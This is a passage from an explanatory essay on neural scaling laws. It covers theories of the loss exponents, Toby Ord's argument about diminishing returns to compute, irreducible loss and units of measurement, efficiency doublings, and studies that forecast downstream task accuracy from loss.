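L = a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3) + E,

where ℓ is the number of layers, τ is a measure of training time, E is the irreducible loss, and a, b and c are constants. The 1/ℓ term arises because most layers do similar work and mainly average out one another's errors. The last power comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As a prediction approaches near-certainty, the signal that drives further learning fades, and Liu derives a slowdown with an exponent of 1/3 whatever the frequencies of skills in the data.

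The parameter count N is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³ and the size terms become N^(−1/3), close to the measured exponent of 0.34. Training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6) when compute C is divided optimally between model size and text.

Liu fitted the formula, with its exponents left free, to about 200 of the DeepMind models. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, compared with predictions of 1 and 1/3. The exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is too imprecise to be very informative. Liu's account still has a better record for language than the other two, because Liu derived values for the exponents instead of taking them from the data. But the formula adds its terms together, and the experiments at Meta found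 that the gains from size and data do not simply add.

### Could a better design make loss fall faster?

Liu answers yes, because in this account the exponents come mainly from design features that someone could change. If layers did different work, each building on the last, a modest, fixed number of layers might be enough. If a network first narrowed its vocabulary to a few plausible tokens, training might converge much faster. Liu estimates the best case for each change, and the last column follows from the exponents.

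| Change | Reducible loss with the best use of compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| None | C^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Layers that build on one another | C^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| Much faster convergence | C^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Both | C^(−1/2) | 4 times |

Liu hopes for these outcomes but has not demonstrated them, and is less confident about the faster convergence. Even in the best case, the 1/m term remains, because Liu has no good idea for making representation more efficient.

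Under the manifold and quantization accounts, the exponent depends mainly on the data, which leaves much less room for such gains. The Baidu team's results support these accounts, since the exponents varied far more between speech and language than between two designs for the same task. But Liu would also expect the similar exponents of LSTMs and transformers, because both end in a softmax and represent tokens in a space of limited width. The cleaner evidence that data sets the exponent comes from images and artificial tasks, and it may not carry over to language.

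### Curves that bend

None of these accounts gives a reason for loss to stop falling before it reaches the irreducible level, and Liu explicitly predicts that it will keep falling until then. But they do allow the slope to change, as in the pancake example. The frequencies of skills might also stop following a single power law. And a network wide enough to give every feature its own direction would have no interference left, so its loss would fall faster than 1/m.

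Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves with bends. With a single bend it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/x₀)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where y is the loss or error and x is the size, data or compute. Well below x₀ the exponent is c₀, well above it the exponent is c₀ + c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. They fitted this formula and four simpler ones to the smaller training sets in a public collection of results, then predicted performance on the larger ones. The bending curve predicted best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, and no rival managed more than 14% of either. A formula with enough bends can fit almost any smooth curve, so its success on results held back from the fit is the more impressive part.

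Much of that advantage came from predicting performance on tasks. The bending formula predicted best on three of the collection's five curves for language-model loss, but an ordinary power law plus a constant was typically off by less than 0.2% on all five. Bends in loss itself have been slight over the ranges tested. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* describes them with the sum of two power laws above a constant floor. The power law that falls more slowly eventually dominates the other, so the reducible loss keeps falling but at a lower rate.

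Sharp bends in a scaling curve are hard to predict. Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers and found that performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately, but only when they gave it results from networks trained on at least 720 examples, well past the bend. So if loss has followed a power law over a long range, that is good evidence about the next modest increase in size, but loss could still begin to fall faster or slower further on.

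## Does the power law show that scaling is inefficient?

Toby Ord calculates that doubling a language model's accuracy takes about a million times the compute. The arithmetic is right for Ord's definition of accuracy, but that definition counts loss that no model could remove. The Chinchilla formula implies that halving only the reducible part of the loss takes between 50 and 90 times the compute. Neither number is the compute needed to double a model's intelligence, because that depends on how intelligence relates to loss.

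### Ord's argument

In *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025, Ord agrees that scaling has produced remarkable systems and asks what they cost. The argument starts from Kaplan's laws. Loss measures inaccuracy, so Ord defines accuracy as its reciprocal, a = 1/L. Since loss falls as C^(−0.05), accuracy rises as C^0.05, the twentieth root of compute. Turned around, this is

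C = k·a^20,

where k is a constant. To double accuracy, a developer must double compute 20 times, and 2^20 is about a million. Kaplan's own graph shows this, since the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. By the same method, the parameters required grow as the 13th power of accuracy and the training tokens as the 11th.

Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord points out that this power is rarely higher than 3 in practice. A problem with a power of 20 would seldom count as tractable. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results look even worse, because the curve of loss against compute flattens slightly even on logarithmic axes.

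Ord sees the same pattern in OpenAI's products. Training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase of roughly 70 times per generation. Each model was clearly better than the last, but in most areas of life people would expect that from 70 times the resources, and would see the need for another 70-fold increase as proof that the approach was failing to scale. Another of Ord's examples is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose accuracy on competition mathematics rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so equal gains required exponentially growing resources. Ord compares this to a brute-force search that tries every possible answer in turn.

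Ord thinks scaling is inefficient even with better algorithms. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that each year training compute grew fourfold and algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these made "effective compute" grow twelvefold a year. But Ord argues that better algorithms only lower the constant k in the power law and leave its exponent of 20 unchanged.

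The evidence on that last point is mixed. The Baidu experiments support Ord, since better designs shifted the loss curve without making it steeper. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that much algorithmic progress helps large models more than small ones, which amounts to a larger scaling exponent. Even if Ord is right about the exponent, a constant that falls threefold every year, rather than just once, would offset a millionfold increase in required compute in less than 13 years without any growth in computing.

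### Why companies scale anyway

Ord's essay does not conclude that the companies made a mistake. When researchers discovered the scaling laws, training runs were so cheap that a large company could afford one thousands of times larger than any before it. The possible payoff was also enormous, since a sufficiently capable system might replace more than half of all human labor. A developer could accept very poor returns per operation and still profit, provided that it built something valuable before running out of money.

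Financial returns might also grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If revenue grew faster than compute, each extra dollar of compute would bring in more than the last. Ord notes that this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Profits from one model could then pay for the next until power, chips or training text became the limit. Scaling might also produce a system that can find the algorithmic improvements human researchers now look for, and progress would then no longer depend on scale alone. Ord concludes that AI progress is impressive relative to the time taken, even if it is poor relative to the resources used.

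Ord restated this view in February 2026 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was neutral on whether the scaling laws for pretraining would continue to hold, but claimed that adding more chips would produce fewer practical benefits and that scaling would drive AI progress roughly half as strongly as it had since 2020. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward. He allowed that new ways to use compute might replace the old ones, as successive technologies had sustained Moore's law, the long-running trend of ever cheaper computing.

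Part of Ord's evidence is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called it a disappointment and said OpenAI released it quietly and soon planned to retire it. That is some evidence of poor value, but Ord also says a full GPT generation took 70 times the compute. A tenfold increase is slightly more than half of that step on a logarithmic scale, so users should have expected a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

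Another forum member, Ben West, asked about two graphs in which OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. West suggested that the economics might work if the value of AI grows as fast as its cost. Ord replied that this would require revenue to rise in proportion to compute (a power of 1), whereas loss falls with a power of only 0.05, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence for such a messy relationship to produce such a neat number. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could buy. We can't tell which caused the other just because both rose together for a few years. But the power of 1 describes revenue in dollars and the power of 0.05 describes loss in nats, so both could be correct without contradicting the scaling law.

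### Leaving out the irreducible loss

Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the whole loss, but Kaplan's team guessed that about 1.7 nats of that loss might be irreducible. If so, the millionfold increase in compute that halved the loss from 6 to 3 cut the reducible part by more than two thirds, from 4.3 to 1.3. Halving the loss again would then be impossible with any amount of compute, because 1.5 is below 1.7. Ord's measure therefore makes past progress look smaller than it was and sets a future target that may be impossible.

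The Chinchilla formula gives a cleaner estimate because it separates the two parts. If a developer always divides compute between parameters and text in the best way, the formula becomes

L = E + K·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α + β),

where K is a constant. DeepMind's published exponents make κ about 0.154 and the replication's make it about 0.178. The compute needed then grows as the power 1/κ of the reciprocal of the reducible loss. In the table, the figures for parameters and tokens refer only to the part of the reducible loss that each one controls.

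| Resource | Ord's power | Power for reducible loss, published fit | Power for reducible loss, refit | Increase that halves the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 20 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 49 to 91 times |
| Parameters | 13 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 7 to 8 times |
| Tokens | 11 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7 to 12 times |

Fogelson and colleagues also arrive at about 90 times the compute. In the podcast, Ord says that a millionfold increase is needed each time "to halve the amount of this error that's remaining". If he means the error that a better model could still remove, his figure overstates the compute needed by a factor of more than 10,000.

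The correction also changes the apparent improvement between GPT generations. By Ord's measure, 70 times the compute raises accuracy by 24%, while the published Chinchilla exponents imply that it removes 48% of the reducible loss. Neither figure was measured on the GPT models, which OpenAI did not train on the same text or with the best balance of model size and data. An irreducible loss would also produce the slight flattening that Ord took as a sign of worse scaling.

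The size of the correction depends on the floor, which nobody knows well. Over Kaplan's range, from 6 to 3 nats, the reducible loss falls by 70% if the floor is 1.7 and by 60% if it is 1. The floor is much lower in Meta's alternative formula than in the Chinchilla formula, so halving the reducible loss could take well over 90 times the compute. It would take Ord's figure of a million times only if text were perfectly predictable, with a floor of zero.

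### Relabeling the vertical axis

Even after subtracting a floor from the loss, we have to choose a unit for the score. Suppose a network has a reducible loss of 1 nat, and every 90-fold increase in compute halves that loss. Each of the last five columns below is a possible score for the same four networks, where R is the reducible loss.

| Compute | R | Loss removed (1 − R) | Number of halvings | 1/R | (1/R)^6.5 | (1/R)^13 |
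|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 2 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 8,100 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 2 | 4 | 8,100 | 66 million |
| 729,000 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 3 | 8 | 729,000 | 530 billion |

All five scores put the networks in the same order. But when the scores are plotted against compute on linear axes, the first three show shrinking gains, the fourth is a straight line and the fifth curves upward. Someone who saw only the fifth score would say that returns to compute were increasing.

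The same trick works for any measure that rises steadily with compute. Suppose a score is y = f(C), where f always rises, and let g be any other rising function. Replace every score y with

h(y) = g(f⁻¹(y)).

The new score equals g(C) and ranks every network exactly as the old one did. Returns diminish if we choose g(C) = log C, stay constant if g(C) = C, and increase if g(C) = C². We can therefore learn about intelligence from a curve's shape only if we have an independent reason to prefer its units.

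It is fair to object that nobody would choose to measure intelligence by the 13th power of anything, and relabeling gives no reason to believe that returns are increasing. But Ord's reciprocal also needs a justification, and the Forethought essay simply introduces it as a definition. Perplexity is at least as natural a choice. It falls from 403 to 20 as the loss falls from 6 nats to 3, so the millionfold increase in compute that doubles Ord's accuracy makes the model about 20 times better by this measure.

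A unit is a better measure of returns if it counts something people want, such as working programs or correct diagnoses. Even then, Fogelson and colleagues show that closely related units can behave very differently. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but the same results can be stated as "nines of reliability" (90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three), which have no upper limit. The researchers argue that on a task with many steps, the error rate is roughly proportional to reducible loss once errors are rare. Each 90-fold increase in compute then halves the error rate, so the success rate rises by less each time while the number of nines rises by a constant amount.

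This choice affects what a large budget buys. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose compute grows by a factor b each year with one whose compute grows by a smaller factor a. With a score P and the same starting compute C₀, the gap between them after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

If the score P has a ceiling, the gap between the two developers' scores shrinks toward zero, because both approach the same limit. If P is the logarithm of compute, the gap is t·ln(b/a), which grows forever. Under a mild condition on its growth, a score with no ceiling leaves a lasting gap unless it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Other pairs of measures with and without a ceiling are a chess program's win rate and its playing strength, and a model's success rate on tasks of fixed length and the longest task it can manage.

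The returns to scaling depend on what the user needs. A user who needs a program to beat every human at chess gains nothing from further scaling once any phone can do it, but a user who needs to beat other programs may keep gaining. Ord (2026) encounters a similar problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* when modeling AI systems that improve themselves, finding it "remarkably unclear" what the variable for a system's capability should represent, since researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure. Whether a more capable system improves faster in those models can depend on how capability is measured. For instance, if a capability score grows exponentially over time, its logarithm grows linearly.

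### The price of the next nat

Reducing loss takes a lot of compute, whatever units we use to measure intelligence. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats under the published constants. The next table shows the compute needed to remove each 0.05 nats from that starting point, with κ = 0.154 and compute always divided optimally between model size and training data.

| Fall in reducible loss | Increase in compute for this step | Total increase from the start |
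|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.20 | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.20 to 0.15 | 6.5 times | 28 times |
| 0.15 to 0.10 | 14 times | 390 times |
| 0.10 to 0.05 | 91 times | 36,000 times |

The last step lowers loss by the same amount as the first but takes about 90 times as much compute as everything before it. This part of Ord's case still holds after both the subtraction and the relabeling. To keep lowering loss through scale alone, a developer needs steeply more compute for each further improvement, and only a smaller E or a larger κ would change how steeply that requirement rises.

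The argument still lacks a value for each 0.05-nat fall in loss. For value to grow as fast as compute in this example, the last step would have to be worth about 90 times all the earlier ones put together. That is more plausible if the quantization model is right, because the same fall in loss then represents many more skills at the end than at the start.

### Do solvable tasks run out?

A theorem in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) appears to show diminishing returns without relying on loss. It concerns a series of increasingly capable systems and a fixed collection of tasks, each with some probability of being drawn. Let U(n) be the probability that system n can solve a randomly drawn task, and let Δ(n) = U(n+1) − U(n) be the gain from moving to the next system.

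The proof is short. Majumdar assumes that each system can still solve everything its predecessor could, so U never falls. Since U is a probability, it also cannot exceed 1. All the gains together therefore add up to at most 1:

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + Δ(3) + … ≤ 1.

If an endless series of gains has a finite total and no gain is negative, the gains must shrink toward zero. For example, a score that cannot exceed 100% can gain ten percentage points at most ten times.

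The theorem is correct, but it would hold for any learner, including a perfectly efficient one that solved every task at the second step and had nothing left to gain. It also doesn't specify when gains must start to shrink. Successive systems could solve 1%, 3%, 9%, 27% and 81% of the tasks, with each gain three times the last, and still satisfy the theorem as long as the gains shrink at some later point. Nor does it specify how much larger each system is than the one before, so a step could be one more parameter or a thousand times the compute.

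Majumdar derives a bound for an idealized predictor that averages over all hypotheses up to a certain length. The gain from allowing longer hypotheses is at most twice the probability that the predictor originally assigned to the excluded hypotheses. But a hypothesis's length here is that of its shortest possible description, which has no simple relation to the number of parameters in a neural network, so the bound does not predict when gains from larger networks will become small.

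The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look. Larger models sometimes lose abilities, and Ord says that GPT-4.5 was worse than its predecessor at quite a few things. More importantly, people give better systems harder work. A program that could write only short functions one year may be given whole projects the next, and the fixed collection of tasks then no longer describes what people want from it. Majumdar leaves changing tasks to future work. Even within a fixed collection, the theorem weights tasks by how often they come up, so curing a disease could count for less than writing a routine email. The theorem mostly restates the fact that a percentage cannot keep rising by equal amounts forever.

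### Paying with efficiency

If each further fall in loss requires a large multiple of the previous compute, continued progress depends on compute becoming cheaper or budgets growing. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, puts this into a formula. The practical burden of training is the energy it uses, which is power P multiplied by time T:

P·T = C / efficiency.

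Here C is the abstract amount of work in the scaling law, and efficiency is the amount of that work done per joule. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token and better software can all raise it. Lu then supposes that a developer has the same physical budget every year and that efficiency doubles β times a year. If the developer starts with one year's worth of compute, the fraction of the original reducible loss left after t years is

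X(t) = [1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2)]^(−κ).

The expression in square brackets is the growth in total compute. Lu's illustration uses κ = 0.063, much smaller than the Chinchilla value, so the table shows the result after ten years for both values.

| Efficiency doubles | Growth in total compute | Reducible loss left, κ = 0.063 | Reducible loss left, κ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 times | 86% | 69% |
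| Every two years | 90 times | 75% | 50% |
| Every 16 months | 347 times | 69% | 41% |

If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, a developer with a fixed annual budget can halve the reducible loss in a decade, assuming the Chinchilla exponent. Without any doublings, it would take about 90 years.

Lu concludes that repeated doublings of efficiency "are not optional". This is true if the physical budget stays constant, but budgets have grown too. Ord cites twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, and at that rate a 90-fold increase takes less than two years. Efficiency gains become necessary only when companies can no longer multiply their spending, which must happen eventually because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

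To show that such doublings occur, Lu cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. By another estimate, the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Lu warns against comparing the two rates directly. The second estimate also concerns the cost of using a model rather than training one. Both estimates show that the resources needed to match a level some model has already reached fall quickly, which is weaker evidence about the resources needed for new capabilities.

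On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord objected that people treat these savings as unlimited, "like manna from heaven", when they will eventually reach a limit. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that human brains use far less energy than current models, which suggests that the limit may be far off. Ord agreed, but thought the amount of data language models need suggested that reaching it would take a different kind of learning system.

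## How do small falls in loss turn into better performance on tasks?

A fall of 0.002 nats in average loss can turn a model that usually fails at reasoning problems into one that usually solves them, or it can make no noticeable difference. The effect depends on which predictions improved, and the average doesn't show this. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how loss relates to test scores, and have found a close relationship for some tests and a weak one for others.

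### Why the last fractions of loss might matter most

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict for a model that knows vocabulary and grammar, and the loss gives every token the same weight. Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires real reasoning, such as the result of a calculation. A better model raises the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The average loss falls by

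(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1)/1,000 = 2.197/1,000 ≈ 0.0022 nats.

The Chinchilla formula predicts a fall eight times as large from doubling a network of 70 billion parameters.

Gwern makes a similar argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* by following a model through its training. The figures are rough and in bits per character (one bit is 0.69 nats).

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
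| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, along with plurals and punctuation |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader |

More than four fifths of the fall in loss from 8 bits per character to the human level comes before the sentences make much sense. As an example of what a model learns later, Gwern gives a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks the pronoun at random loses one bit, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 70 or so characters, yet every reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Writing a story in which someone is alive and then, ten sentences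 later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest" and compares them to human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, but people differ in how they handle rare choices, and one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison. A post in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggests that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem.

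But the loss would also fall by 0.0022 nats if the model got slightly better at the other 999 tokens, for instance by raising the probability it gives each correct token from 0.5 to 0.5011, which nobody would notice. Gwern raises a similar doubt, that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. The argument shows that a tiny fall in loss can be valuable, but not how often it is.

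Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that average loss hides useful information. They ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this ranking with the models' scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. They then ran the models over solutions written by stronger models and recorded how well each one predicted every token. A combination of these measurements reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests they had held back.

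When Patel and colleagues limited their procedure to one measurement, it most often chose how frequently a model's top guess matched the solution, with extra weight on rare tokens. That fits Gwern's argument fairly well, but rare tokens don't necessarily take reasoning to predict, and the single measurements chosen this way reached an average correlation of only 0.54 on the held-back tests. The combination of measurements also had an advantage over plain loss, because Patel's team had fitted it to the models' scores on the other tests.

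### Predicting test scores before training

Developers would like to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. From models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of computer code. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would write working Python functions, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For a set of programming problems, it fitted the law

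−(average of ln pass rate) = a·C^(−k),

where a and k are positive constants, and it recorded its predictions before training finished. They were accurate for most groups of problems. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

The method works only if every model in the fit solves each problem at least occasionally, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method therefore predicted how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, but it could not have predicted success on problems they could never solve.

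Meta used a two-step method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, the first step predicts loss from compute. The loss here is the model's loss on the correct answers to a test, rather than on general text. Meta measured it in models trained with up to 10²² operations and extended the trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations planned for the large one. The second step converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. A simple version for a multiple-choice test is

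accuracy = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where g is the accuracy of guessing, L is the loss on the correct answer, L₀ is the loss at which the model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets how steep the curve is.

On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the prediction was only slightly below the finished model's accuracy. This is impressive because the finished model was trained with 3,800 times the compute of the largest run used in the first step. The second step did not have to extrapolate as far, since Meta also fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models, which were larger than the models used in the first step.

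The S-curve makes returns in accuracy look very different from returns in loss. The next table uses invented numbers to show this. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss on the correct answer by a fifth. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, L₀ is 0.8 nats and k is 10.

| Compute | Loss on the correct answer | Fall in loss | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | | 25.8% | |
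| 10 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 33.9% | 8.1 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 62.5% | 28.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 87.4% | 24.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.512 | 0.128 | 96.0% | 8.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.410 | 0.102 | 98.5% | 2.5 |

Each step lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the gain in accuracy more than triples before it shrinks. The gain shrinks at the end because the model has few wrong answers left to correct. On a harder test with the same losses and a midpoint of 0.5 nats, the last two steps would raise accuracy from 40% to 60% and then to 78%. Someone who looked only at the first test would conclude that scaling had stopped working at about the point where it began to help on the harder test.

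### A power law for accuracy itself

In a two-step prediction, errors from the first step carry over into the second. Near the middle of the curve above, a mistake of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost four points. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

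−ln Q = A/C^α,

where A and α are constants for each test. Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted their law to the smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the true score. The error was 0.6% on one set of science questions, but 10% on grade-school mathematics and 13% on a programming test. In a direct comparison, they report an average error of 2.0% of the true score for their law and more than 6% for each of two two-step methods. The law's 4.7% error across all twelve tests suggests that its advantage is smaller than in that comparison.

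This law has a definite implication for returns. Its slope against the logarithm of compute is

dQ/d(ln C) = α·Q·(−ln Q),

which is largest when Q is 1/e, or about 37%. Each doubling of compute therefore adds more accuracy than the last until the model scores about 37% above guessing on this scale, and less after that. Once accuracy is high, −ln Q is close to the error rate, so every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Per added operation, gains start to shrink almost at once: with an α of 0.2, they shrink as soon as Q passes 0.25%. So returns can grow with each doubling while also diminishing in the economist's sense.

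The law assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly, but mislabeled or ambiguous questions may make that impossible. It also works only once a model is clearly better than guessing. Krajewski's team left out results within five points of chance because they were too noisy, and found that the amount of compute needed for a reliable fit varied between tests. Extrapolating 6.7-fold is also much easier than the extrapolations OpenAI and Meta attempted.

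### Tasks that don't follow the curve

Accuracy on tasks often does not improve smoothly as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related accuracy to loss. Only 18 (39%) improved along the smooth curve that the earlier study had proposed. On the other 28, as loss fell, accuracy got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

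The 39% describes how well people could forecast from the available experiments, and better experiments might raise it. Larger networks may still help on the other 61% of tasks, since a sudden rise in performance is an improvement even if nobody could have forecast it. The next section discusses abilities that may appear only when loss passes a threshold. A missing trend may also come from the choice of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models whose losses were too similar, but showed one in another group with a wider range of losses. On a commonsense test, accuracy rose cleanly with falling loss in one study but changed direction in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

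Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected examples. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even when it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on this task, but OpenAI reports that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Performance on other tasks has also fallen and then recovered as models grew. A decline over some range of sizes is therefore weak evidence that still larger models will do worse, although performance on a given task may never recover.

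Post-training can also hide or remove a decline. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models' scores on six tests to estimate how well the best post-trained models did at each level of pretraining compute. Those top scores rose steadily along an S-curve, while base models with more compute quite often scored lower than ones with less. Base models were close to the best post-trained ones on a test of broad knowledge, but far behind on hard mathematics and following instructions. A low score from a large base model may therefore mean that it needs further training to use what it has learned. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, though, because the models also differed in their training text and methods.

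If tasks behave in so many ways, no single formula is likely to fit them all. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast task accuracy instead, using public records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve fitted separately to each task. The S-curves had the larger error even though they were given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

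NeuNeu also received the model's probability for each of 256,000 separate tokens instead of only the average. To test how much this mattered, Hu and colleagues built one version that received average probabilities and another that used only past accuracy. The version with averages did worse than the other on eight of ten standard tests. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the forecast errors were 1.8 points with averages, 0.9 with past accuracy alone and 0.5 with the separate tokens. The useful information was in the individual tokens, which supports the argument about rare tokens. However, NeuNeu forecasts the later stages of a training run for a network of fixed size, so the result doesn't directly measure what a larger network would gain.

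### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how tests are scored. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the correct answer to a question and 0.01 to a wrong option. A larger model is better at recognizing plausible answers, so it assigns them 0.04 and 0.05. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it chooses the wrong option. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the correct answer.

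Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated how closely models' scores tracked their training compute. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge showed a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they instead divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options, the figure dropped to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other tests showed a similar pattern.

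A softer scoring rule does not necessarily make performance easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the correct answer, and found it no more predictable than the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options. Scores become harder to predict once the calculation includes the wrong options. Accuracy can therefore change irregularly even while the probability a model assigns to the correct answers rises smoothly. The irregularity still matters to anyone who relies on the model's choices.

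Loss per token is not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. A loss of 2 nats per token would therefore be 0.51 nats per character with Llama 3's tokenizer and 0.63 with Llama 2's, so two models with the same loss per token could differ by almost a quarter in how well they predict the same text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes this problem.

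The training data matters more. When Krajewski's team replaced their mixture of web pages, code and mathematics with C4, a collection of web text, the models still improved on eight general tests but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Larger networks gain little at a task if their training text hardly covers it, even if their overall loss falls smoothly.

Which models do better at a given loss can depend on the text used to measure that loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another collection of text, using a test of questions about conversations. At the same loss, the RedPajama models did better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, so models trained on it predict code well without necessarily being better at conversation.

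### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

If the training data stays the same, loss appears to be a much better guide. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models from different stages of training. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to a set of tests, and found that the points followed the curve

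L_test ≈ K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are irreducible losses and K and κ are constants. They then changed one feature of the models at a time. A different training text moved the curve substantially. A different tokenizer moved it only a little once they measured loss per byte, and so did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different network design. The size of the network had almost no effect on the curve.

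This means a larger network did better on the tests because it reached a lower loss, with no visible further advantage over a smaller network that reached the same loss by training on more of the same text. Someone who knows how much larger networks lower the loss, and how a test score depends on loss, can then work out how much size contributes to that score.

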